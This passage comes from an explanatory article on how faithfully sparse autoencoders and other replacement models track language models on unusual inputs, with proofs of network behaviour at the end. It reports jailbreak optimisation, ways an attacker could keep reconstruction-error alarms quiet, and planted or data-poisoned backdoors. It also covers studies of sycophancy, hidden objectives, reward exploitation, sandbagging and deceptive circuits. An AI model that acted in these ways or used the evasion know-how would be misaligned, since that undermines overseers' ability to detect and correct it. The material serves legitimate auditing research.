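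The 0.0014 figure is also unstable. With 4,096 activation vectors instead of 2,048, the change in loss was 0.0121, and with 8,192 it was 0.0018. More data should not make the fit nearly nine times worse and then better again, so differences of about 0.01 may be partly noise. Adaptation also raised comprehensiveness on ordinary text, from 1.011 to 1.109 for GPT-2 small, so some of the gain is not specific to unfamiliar inputs.

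The gains were small on a larger model. For a public SAE with 131,072 features on Llama 3.1 8B, adaptation reduced the change in loss on the hallucination prompts from 0.0652 to 0.0602 and raised comprehensiveness from 0.789 to 0.794. Like training on domain-specific text, the method needs a sample of the new inputs, so it can't prepare a dictionary for a kind of input that nobody has collected.

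### Misspelt stories

Suresh and colleagues wanted inputs that were certainly new to the model. They trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, that processed text one character at a time. Its training data was TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories contain almost no spelling mistakes, so misspelt words were new to both the model and the SAEs trained on it. The researchers then set the share of words to misspell and added one mistake to each of those words, by swapping neighbouring letters, hitting a nearby key or changing capitals.

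The number of different features active in a passage rose steadily with the share of misspelt words. When every word was misspelt, a passage activated nearly 30% more features on average than its clean version. Suresh and colleagues call the extra features "spurious" because nothing in the clean text corresponds to them.

The SAE may have produced these features by mistake, or it may have accurately described a change in the model's own processing. The second is a serious possibility because typos also make models less accurate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had typos, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. The effect was milder on a version of the test designed to exclude questions that models may have seen in training. With typos in 75% of the words, Llama fell from 53.7% to 46.3%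 on that version, while the number of active features rose by up to 10%.

To find out whether fidelity has fallen on misspelt text, a researcher would have to score the spliced model on that text. Counting features can't reveal this, because even a faithful dictionary should show a change when the model's processing changes.

### Features linked to successful jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues also gave 9,938 jailbreak prompts from a public collection to Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model graded the replies and classified 4,571 of the jailbreaks as successful. The researchers then ran Llama's activations at the last token of each prompt through an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on chats. They picked the 100 features whose activity correlated most strongly with success. Successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these on average, compared with 5.3 for failed ones.

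Choosing the features this way exaggerates the gap, because some of the 65,536 features will correlate with success by luck, and the selection favours those. As a rough estimate, if no feature had any real connection with success and each was active on about 8% of prompts, picking the 100 strongest correlations would produce a gap of about two features. The 8% figure is the average for the chosen features. Most features in an SAE are active much less often, so chance probably contributes less than this estimate. Luck therefore can't account for most of the observed gap of 4.9, although a fresh set of prompts would give a more reliable figure.

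A bigger problem is that the selection method determines which group has more of the selected features. If the researchers had picked the 100 features most correlated with failure, the failed jailbreaks would have had more of them. The same would happen with almost any two groups of prompts that differ in topic or style. The 10.2 and 5.3 show that the SAE represents some difference between the groups, but not that successful jailbreaks are more unusual.

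The total number of active features is better evidence for that claim because it involves no selection. It was also higher for successful jailbreaks, but the difference is modest. A classifier based only on the number of additional features identified 67.4% of the successful jailbreaks and 68.0% of the failed ones, compared with 50% of each for guessing.

The researchers then trained small additions to the layers before the SAE, so that successful jailbreaks would produce feature activations closer to the average for failed ones. On 1,988 held-out prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%. The model's MMLU score hardly changed, and it refused slightly fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. The SAE, which was trained on chats, must therefore have captured something connected with refusal.

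Suresh and colleagues interpret this as removing distracting features that had camouflaged the harmful request. The technique may equally have taught the model to enter the state that normally precedes a refusal. A second experiment also raises doubts about whether the technique corrects for unusual input. They trained the model to treat error-filled speech transcripts more like clean text, and its accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose by 8.9 percentage points. But accuracy on the clean text also rose, by 7.9 points, so most of the benefit may have come from the additional training.

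### Reconstruction error as an alarm

Even if a rise in error or in active features doesn't prove that a dictionary has failed, it can tell an analyst that an input is unusual. The scrambled request that filled an attribution graph with error nodes was a failure of this visible kind. Suresh and colleagues combine the two signals in an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ z_i log( (1 − p_i) / p_i )

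The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the training text. In the second term, z_i is the strength of feature i and p_i is the share of training examples on which it was active. A feature active on half of the training examples adds nothing, while one active on 1 in 1,000 adds about 7 times its strength. The score therefore rises when rare features fire.

On the small GPT-2, this score was higher for a random passage with typos in 80% of its words than for a random clean one 99.9% of the time. With typos in 20% of the words, this fell to 81.5%, still better than two standard detection methods that don't use an SAE.

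The score measures how unfamiliar a text is, not how dangerous it is. It averaged 528 on the training stories, 569 when half the words had typos, and 600 on correctly printed Shakespeare. On Llama 3.1 8B, which was probably trained on plenty of typos, the scores for clean and misspelt stories overlapped more.

False alarms also become a problem when the inputs of interest are rare. One threshold the researchers tried caught 99.8% of the heavily misspelt passages and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. Suppose a company used an alarm with the same rates on a million messages, 100 of which were the kind it was looking for. The alarm would catch nearly all 100, but it would also flag about 23,000 ordinary messages. It may still help the company decide which messages to examine more closely, but an analyst would have to read about 230 ordinary messages for each one the company was looking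 for.

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that such alarms work worst when the unusual inputs resemble ordinary ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) used only the features, not the reconstruction error. At several layers, they compared each image's features with the average features of the class the classifier predicted, and flagged images that were too different. On one of their two classifiers, a threshold that passed 95% of ordinary photographs passed only 3.5% of images of handwritten digits, but 83.8% of images in a test set whose categories are close to the classifier's own.

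The method still beat the seven existing methods in the comparison on that classifier, averaged over eight such test sets. It also did better with several layers than with the last layer alone. For example, blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs were easiest to detect in earlier layers. An alarm that monitors only one layer of a language model may likewise miss differences visible in another.

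### Small errors and wrong features

An alarm based on reconstruction error can't detect when a dictionary rebuilds the activations correctly from the wrong features. Suppose a model represents concept A by the direction (1, 0), concept B by (0, 1) and concept C by (0.71, 0.71). If A and B are both active with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 1). An SAE can rebuild this vector perfectly from A and B, but it can also do so from C alone, with strength 1.41. The usual sparsity penalty is the sum of the strengths, which is 2 for A and B but only 1.41 for C, so the SAE uses C even though that concept isn't present.

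The same thing can happen when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which many researchers believe is normal. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how well dictionaries work on such activations when concepts appear in new combinations. They generated artificial activations from known concepts and left certain combinations out of the training data. In the simplest version, concept 1 appears with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 appear together only in the test. The task was to tell from the recovered features whether concept 1 was strongly active. A method that relied on concept 2 as a clue would fail.

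This tests whether a dictionary can handle inputs that are rare only because they combine familiar features in new ways. When the researchers supplied the true dictionary and searched for the best few features separately for each input, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97%, even with 10,000 concepts, so a dictionary can in principle handle them. But the features that SAEs found were no more useful than the raw activations, and more training data did not fix this.

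An SAE could fail because its encoder picks the wrong features or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. To find out which mattered more, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the slower search. Performance barely improved because the learned directions were substantially wrong, which no method of choosing among them could fix.

An older technique, which alternates between searching for features and improving the dictionary, did better on small problems. It reached 92% on the new combinations with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. But it also failed to learn the right directions when there were thousands of concepts.

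These activations were artificial, and real ones may be easier or harder. The researchers also tried the older technique on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, where it slightly outperformed SAEs at classifying text. But those tests used familiar kinds of input, and the researchers note that no public benchmark holds out combinations of concepts in natural language. We still don't know how often a real dictionary gets a new combination wrong.

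Lim and colleagues give an example from a real model in which an explanation changes greatly while the loss hardly changes. On a prompt where GPT-2 small should predict "American", they took three features and added up how much more each one favoured nationality words than unrelated words. The total was −0.55 with the original transcoder, so the features appeared to push away from nationalities, and +1.39 after adaptation. The features fired with exactly the same strengths in both cases. Across all the hallucination prompts, the two versions differed in average loss by less than 0.05.

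This prompt is probably an extreme case, because the researchers picked the three features by their importance after adaptation. In a fairer test, where they picked features using only the original transcoder and ordinary text, a feature's effect kept its sign in 93–96% of cases. Most explanations would still hold after the adaptation, but an analyst could not tell which ones from the average loss.

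### Attacks that survive reconstruction

An attacker can search for inputs on which a dictionary fails, or for inputs that cause harm without setting off an alarm. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) studies SAEs as a defence against automated jailbreaks, but its results also show how well a model with an SAE spliced in imitates the original under attack. In one experiment on Gemma 2 9B, strings of text optimised against the original model made it comply with harmful requests 77% of the time. With an SAE in layer 20, the same strings worked only about 14% of the time, so the two versions behaved differently in at least about 63% of cases.

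That helps the defence but makes the spliced model less useful for predicting what the original would do. The SAE doesn't necessarily lack an important concept, because strings optimised this closely for one model tend to be fragile, and other small disturbances can also stop them working.

Saiyed and colleagues also optimised strings against the spliced models themselves. The median success rate across six models was 19%, compared with 55% for attacks on the originals. In a spliced model, the later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, so these attacks cannot have depended on anything in the reconstruction error. On Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of them also worked on the original model. Some jailbreaks therefore seem to work through information that the dictionary represents, and they may not produce a large reconstruction error.

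The study did not measure the error on these strings, so it doesn't show that an attacker can deliberately keep the error low, though there is no obvious reason why this would be impossible. An attacker with a copy of the dictionary can calculate the error as the defender can, and discard any attempt that would set off the alarm. Saiyed and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small changes to an input altered which SAE features were active. An alarm that catches accidental oddities such as typos may therefore be much less effective against people who know how it works.

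### Matching a layer or matching the next token

Average loss on ordinary text can also lead researchers to choose the wrong replacement. In *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, Yu, Wang and Chen (2026) replaced several consecutive blocks of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model with a single module that needs less compute. They trained one version of the module to reproduce the output of the blocks it replaced and another to predict the next token. Everything else, including the number of training updates, was the same.

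The version trained on next tokens was better by 0.19 nats per token on text like the training data, a large difference, but the version trained to reproduce the blocks' output did better in all nine comparisons on shifted text. A developer who chose by loss on familiar text would have picked the version that did worse on shifted text.

Yu and colleagues wanted to make the model more efficient to run, not easier to interpret, and their module had no dictionary. But the result fits Olah's argument that a copy is less likely to diverge from the original if it has to match the original's intermediate steps, as transcoders do in training.

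## Hidden triggers and rare behaviours

The tests so far used inputs that someone had collected, such as misspelt stories, financial filings and known jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger. It is harder to test for because the trigger may be known only to the person who planted it. AI safety researchers often assume that the behaviour people most need to know about occurs on rare inputs, and backdoors are the extreme case. If that assumption is right, fidelity on ordinary text is weak evidence about safety.

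### A trigger the test never contains

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a backdoor that makes it continue in French after one particular sequence of five tokens. Its replacement matches the original on every other input but lacks the backdoor, so it continues in English after that sequence.

If the test text were random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of a particular five-token trigger starting at any given position would be 1/50,000^5, or about 3 × 10^−24. SAEBench's default 409,600 token positions would contain about 10^−18 triggers on average. Real text isn't random, but whoever plants a backdoor can pick a phrase that nobody writes.

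On this test, the replacement has 100% top-token agreement, a KL divergence of zero and 100% loss recovered. On a triggered prompt, the original might give the first French word a probability of 99% and the replacement 0.1%, a divergence of about 6.8 nats. Training the replacement on text without the trigger wouldn't correct this error.

### Models that switch language

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to a real backdoor when an SAE replaces part of a model's activations. The experiments used Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless planted backdoors. Adding one invented Latin phrase to an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and adding another makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

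The researchers trained SAEs on the 8-billion-parameter model with different amounts of triggered text. They looked for the single feature that best distinguished triggered prompts from other text. The table gives the best F1 score for the French trigger. A score of 1 means the feature was active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else.

| Triggered examples in the SAE's training data | Layer 15 | Layer 26 |
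|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The first row shows the situation of an auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. The 0.82 is better than one might expect, but computing it required triggered prompts, which this auditor wouldn't have.

Some of the SAEs trained without triggers had features that could change the model's language. Adding one such feature at layer 15 made the model continue untriggered prompts in French 91% of the time, and another did the same for German 93% of the time. But when the researchers passed the activations on triggered prompts through these SAEs, the model switched to French only 16% of the time and never to German. The SAEs had features for both languages but had lost most of the connection between the Latin trigger phrases and the switch.

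Two SAEs trained on the mixture with 1% triggered examples preserved the switch on 82% of French and 92% of German prompts at the same layer. Antoun and colleagues picked these runs from a search over many settings, so the training data may not explain the whole difference. At layer 26, some SAEs trained without triggers also preserved the switch, at rates of 75% and 92%. By that layer, the model has probably turned much of the trigger's signal into an ordinary signal to write French or German, which the dictionary can represent.

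A copy that has lost a backdoor could still help catch someone using the backdoor. If a company ran both versions on incoming messages, a triggered message would make the original switch language but not the copy. This would take extra computation, and the company would have to distinguish these cases from the copy's ordinary errors.

### Searching for a backdoor

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can backdoor any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ, despite being able to query both. A replacement that lost such a backdoor but was otherwise perfect would be equivalent to the clean version, so neither random tests nor a clever search would reveal how it differed from the original.

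An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with a similar set of labelled examples can train a recogniser the same way. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. But the defender needs roughly as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and someone auditing a model before release may have no examples that contain the trigger.

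### Backdoors learned from harmless-looking data

Training data can also create a backdoor without openly showing the behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model finetuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy finetuned on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

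Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. Every list in the first dataset comes with the name Michael, so training on that dataset alone doesn't establish whether the German tendency is tied to the name or to the task of listing numbers. The clean lists show that the task alone isn't tied to German, which leaves the name. A developer who tested only the 5,000 lists would have concluded that they were harmless.

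The effect was smaller with data that a well-meaning developer might use. Some developers pair examples of cheating with a prompt that explicitly asks for it, hoping that the model won't cheat without the prompt. When trained only on such examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about as often as before training. When the examples made up 20% of a mixture with ordinary answers, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate hardly changed under a normal prompt, so a test with only normal prompts would have missed the increase.

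These triggers are much more common than a secret phrase. A large set of chats would probably include some users called Michael, but they would have little effect on an average fidelity score.

### Rare answers to ordinary questions

Some behaviour is rare without any trigger. If 1 query in 10 million produces a harmful answer, a service that handles a billion queries will produce about 100 such answers. By the 3/n rule, ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million queries without a harmful answer.

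A rare behaviour can also come from an unlikely answer, because a chatbot usually picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

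Another model judged the answers, and most of the Llama answers it flagged as harmful probably were harmful. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would give 63% of requests at least one flagged answer. But it flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo 3 7B, which would be unlikely if it made errors that often.

Fidelity scores are insensitive to rare answers even when the test includes a question that can produce them. Suppose the original model starts a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the replacement does so with probability 1 in 100 million. They agree on the top token, and the difference adds only about 0.0008 nats to the KL divergence at that position. Someone who used the replacement to estimate the risk of a harmful answer would underestimate it by a factor of 10,000.

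### Estimating rare rates from smaller samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the queries that come closest to causing a failure. For each query they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour, which is usually above zero even if the model nearly always refuses. Let Q(n) be the probability that only 1 query in n exceeds. The statistics of extreme values suggest that, for large n,

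−ln Q(n) = A n^(−c),

where A and c are constants. The researchers fit them to the 10 highest probabilities in a small test set.

Suppose a test gives Q(100) = 1 in a million and Q(1,000) = 1 in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third each time n grows tenfold, it reaches 4.1 at n = 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have about a 1.7% chance of producing the behaviour.

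Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

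These forecasts are useful, but they extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six. The researchers also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution. Even then, a secret trigger would defeat the method, because behaviour on ordinary queries doesn't indicate what happens when the trigger appears.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They studied models with one to four layers and much lower rates, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

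Importance sampling is one way to estimate how often a rare output occurs. It searches for inputs that produce the output, samples them more often than they naturally occur, and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. If half of the new samples produce the output, and each of those inputs is a million times more common in the new sample than in the original distribution, the estimated rate is 0.5 × 10^−6, or 1 in 2 million.

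The other kind extrapolates from the model's activations on ordinary samples to rarer ones. The better of the two methods tested splits each activation into two parts, assumes that the parts vary independently, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Both kinds of method beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, not natural text, and the rare output was always a single token. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which a developer wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out this problem and note that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs because the search finds no input that produces them. In their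 comparison of methods that use activations, the recombination method did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Their new method often did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They sample from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers, then correct for the steering. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

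### Could these methods estimate disagreement?

Wu and Hilton define their problem for any yes-or-no property of a model's output. One could treat the original and its replacement as a single model that outputs two answers, and estimate how often the answers differ. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Jones and colleagues tried this, but it seems possible in principle.

Measuring the overall rate of disagreement usually requires no special method, since the replacements of language models described earlier often disagree with their originals on a tenth to a half of test tokens. Estimating how often the original gives a harmful answer and the replacement refuses would be more useful. Researchers could search for inputs that make this combination likely, then correct the estimate for oversampling them. They could also adapt Jones and colleagues' approach to forecast the largest KL divergence among many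 queries from the largest in a small sample, but they would have to check that divergences follow a similar curve.

Neither search nor extrapolation would work for a well-hidden backdoor that the replacement had lost. A search has to find an input that triggers the backdoor, which Goldwasser and colleagues showed can be infeasible, and extrapolation needs some sign of the backdoor in the sample. Even a correct estimate wouldn't help much against an attacker who knows the trigger.

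### Harmful behaviour in ordinary conversations

Other harmful behaviour doesn't depend on unusual inputs. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can appear whenever a user disagrees with a correct answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the invented example of a medical chatbot that tells a user who has fainted to go to hospital, then agrees when the user says it's probably just stress.

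Average fidelity is more informative about behaviour like sycophancy. If 1 chat in 20 gives the model an opportunity to be sycophantic and the average error is 0.05 nats, the E/q bound limits the mean error on those chats to 1 nat. But the test has to use chats, because web text contains few conversations in which someone argues with a chatbot.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about which behaviours are easy to notice. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made 10 guesses about its hidden behaviour. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond appeared in ordinary replies, and the agent reliably found them just by chatting.

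The agent had much more trouble with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for examining the models' internals helped. A tool that had the model write the user's side of a conversation did help, because it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, which used the model itself and no replacement model, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

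Since the researchers planted all these behaviours, the results can't show how common such behaviours are in deployed models. They do show that harmful behaviour can be common or rare, so the premise that it occurs on rare inputs is too general.

SAEs gave the agent little benefit overall, but they clearly helped with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Features about AI governance raised the agent's successes on that model from 1 in 16 attempts to 8, although some other tools reached 14 or 15.

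A 2025 study by Marks and others at Anthropic is more encouraging about SAEs. Four teams investigated a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how training rewards its answers. Three teams found the objective, and SAE features were among the tools that helped. An SAE can therefore help people discover something they weren't told to look for.

How far this applies to a real audit depends on the SAE's training text. For a model with this kind of objective, Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder on data that included documents describing the reward flaws, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which documents to include.

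Some models may sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, for example to hide a dangerous ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examined SAE features in models trained to do this. In one model, a feature for admitting possible mistakes was more active on evaluations than on ordinary chats, especially when compared with the same model after a password had unlocked its full ability. The paper treats such features as weak evidence of sandbagging. A fidelity score measured on web text would not cover this behaviour, even though it occurs on standard test questions.

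### When a search finds no deceptive circuit

Barez and colleagues warn that a model may contain a circuit that produces deception even if researchers find none in its replacement, because two models can produce the same outputs by different computations. In their view, the researchers can conclude only that they didn't find such a circuit in the replacement, which is far from a useful safety guarantee. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much of the model they searched, for example by saying that they found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores.

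A failed search can still be some evidence about the original. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the original has a deceptive circuit, and let d be the chance that the search would find it if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after finding nothing is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd).

With π = 10%, this gives:

| Chance that the search would find the circuit | Probability of a circuit after finding none |
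|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 22% | 8% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The 22% is the AuditBench agent's average success rate across all tools on the models that were hardest to audit. Most of those tools did not use an SAE, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a search for circuits might achieve. If the replacement has lost the circuit altogether, d is close to zero and the search gives no information. For example, researchers tracing the German backdoor through the layer-15 SAE that removed it would have had no switch to German to explain.

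Researchers can estimate d by planting behaviours and counting how often auditors find them. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally, because narrow finetuning changes only a small part of a model's representations. The estimate may therefore be too high.

Monitoring the original model's activations avoids the risk that a replacement model has dropped the relevant mechanism. Barez and colleagues cite earlier work that detected hidden backdoor behaviour this way. Such a monitor might catch a backdoor in use, but would probably detect nothing until someone supplied the trigger.

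## Small problems where every input can be checked

A hidden trigger is hard to find because nobody can try every prompt. But some problems are small enough for researchers to try every input, so the result doesn't depend on how they drew a sample. For other problems, they can use a network's weights to prove claims that hold for every input, much as DeCompCert's developers did for decompiled programs.

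### Ten thousand additions

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers from 0 to 99. They wrote each of the 10,000 problems as "calc: a+b=" and plotted each transcoder feature's activity at the equals sign on a 100-by-100 chart. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a particular sum, and a regular grid means it responds to final digits. For these prompts, the chart shows the feature's activity at the equals sign completely.

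The researchers used the charts to correct several labels they had given features after reading examples of ordinary text. One feature had seemed to represent sums ending in 5, because it was active before numbers ending in 5 in those examples. It responded instead to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the wrong one fits 32 + 13. Of the 10,000 problems, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5, and only 200 of those add numbers with those two endings, counting both orders. The wrong label implies that the feature is active on at least 800 problems where it is inactive.

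The researchers also found it hard to tell whether a feature responded only to a few inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in the text. They expect such mistakes to be much worse for features related to refusal, since nobody can list every request a model might refuse.

A short argument shows why the network needs features like the one for 6 and 9. If a feature reads the two numbers directly, its input before the activation threshold has the form f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c, so

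f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one term on the right must be positive too. So a feature that is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step before it can represent the sum.

Charting the transcoder's features doesn't show that Haiku itself adds this way, so the researchers also perturbed Haiku. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the final digits had been 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. These perturbations covered only one problem, so they are much less complete than the charts.

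### Counting the possible prompts

Only the two numbers varied in the addition study. If every token can vary and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of 20-token prompts is

50,000^20 = 5^20 × 10^80 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93.

The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. The table shows how long it would take to run every prompt of a given length at a billion prompts per second.

| Tokens | Possible prompts | Time needed |
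|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 2.5 seconds |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 35 hours |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10^18 | 198 years |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10^93 | 3 × 10^77 years |

Nearly all of these prompts are nonsense. At the 3 nats per token assumed earlier, only about 10^26 of the 20-token prompts are plausible text, but running those would still take 3.6 billion years. Testing only plausible prompts would also miss many attacks, because text optimised to break a model often looks like nonsense.

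### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to cover every input without running each one, described in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. The 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are few enough to run in full, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

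The attention head in each network puts about 3.4 times as much attention on each number as on the next smaller one, and it copies what it attends to into the output. The other parts contribute very little.

To turn this explanation into a proof, the researchers write a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and they prove that the bound holds for any weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A program that always returns zero meets this requirement, but its bound tells us nothing about the network. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest.

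The "cubic" proof requires computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For the input 17, 50, 8, 23, the simpler inputs to check are those that keep 50 as the largest number and 23 as the last, and use either 17 or 8 but not both. If the network answers 50 on all of these, it must also answer 50 on the original input, so the program has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

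Shorter, "sub-cubic" proofs use more of the explanation. For example, attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so the program can group all the numbers that are small enough and assume the worst case for the whole group. The table gives average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
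| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude error bound | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than running every input and loses less than 5 percentage points. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter but loses a further 25 points.

The refinement in the fourth row addresses a common cause of loose bounds. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The score is always zero. But if a program finds the minimum of each part separately, it gets 0 and −10, and can only show that the score is at least −10. This bound is loose because the two minima use different values of y, and y can only have one value at a time. The refinement moves most of what depends on y into one part before taking the minima.

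Bounds were also tighter for networks that the explanation described more accurately, even among proofs of similar length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other methods.

A proof's advantage over running every input grows with input length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. Even for 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, its formula gives very roughly 10^17 operations, which a modern GPU could manage. The main obstacle for language models is that nobody has a comparable argument for a network with many layers and MLPs.

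These bounds involve no sampling error, but they are still averages. A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows the network to be wrong on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker would choose one of those. The true number of errors is about 13,000, which the researchers know only because they could run the network on every input.

### Why small errors add up

A proof that leaves part of a network unexplained must allow for the worst that part could do. Suppose an explanation omits 100 terms, each equal to either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1 in either direction, but in the worst case they add up to 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5 without these terms, the network will almost certainly get it right, but the proof will fail.

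Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. The matrix that determines attention between numbers consists almost entirely of one simple pattern, about 600 times as strong as the next. This matrix is the product of four smaller ones, which the researchers approximated separately to avoid multiplying them out. Each approximation had a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the resulting bound was useless.

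More layers make the problem worse. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, gives a computer-checked proof of a general bound for a network whose layers, numbered from 1 to n, have each been replaced by an approximation. If layer i's replacement has an error of at most ε_i, and layer j can enlarge a difference by a factor of at most L_j, the final error is at most

Σ_i ε_i × L_{i+1} × L_{i+2} × … × L_n.

If each of 20 layers adds an error of up to 0.01 and no layer enlarges the error it receives, the bound on the total error is 0.2. If each layer can double the error it receives, the bound rises to about 10,500, even if the real error stays tiny.

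In the AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross gave another example. Randomly chosen directions in a large space tend to be nearly perpendicular, but proving how close to perpendicular they are requires comparing every pair. A proof that takes less computation would need directions chosen by a systematic rule, which training doesn't necessarily produce. Still, Gross had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling up the proofs.

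### Attempts on larger models

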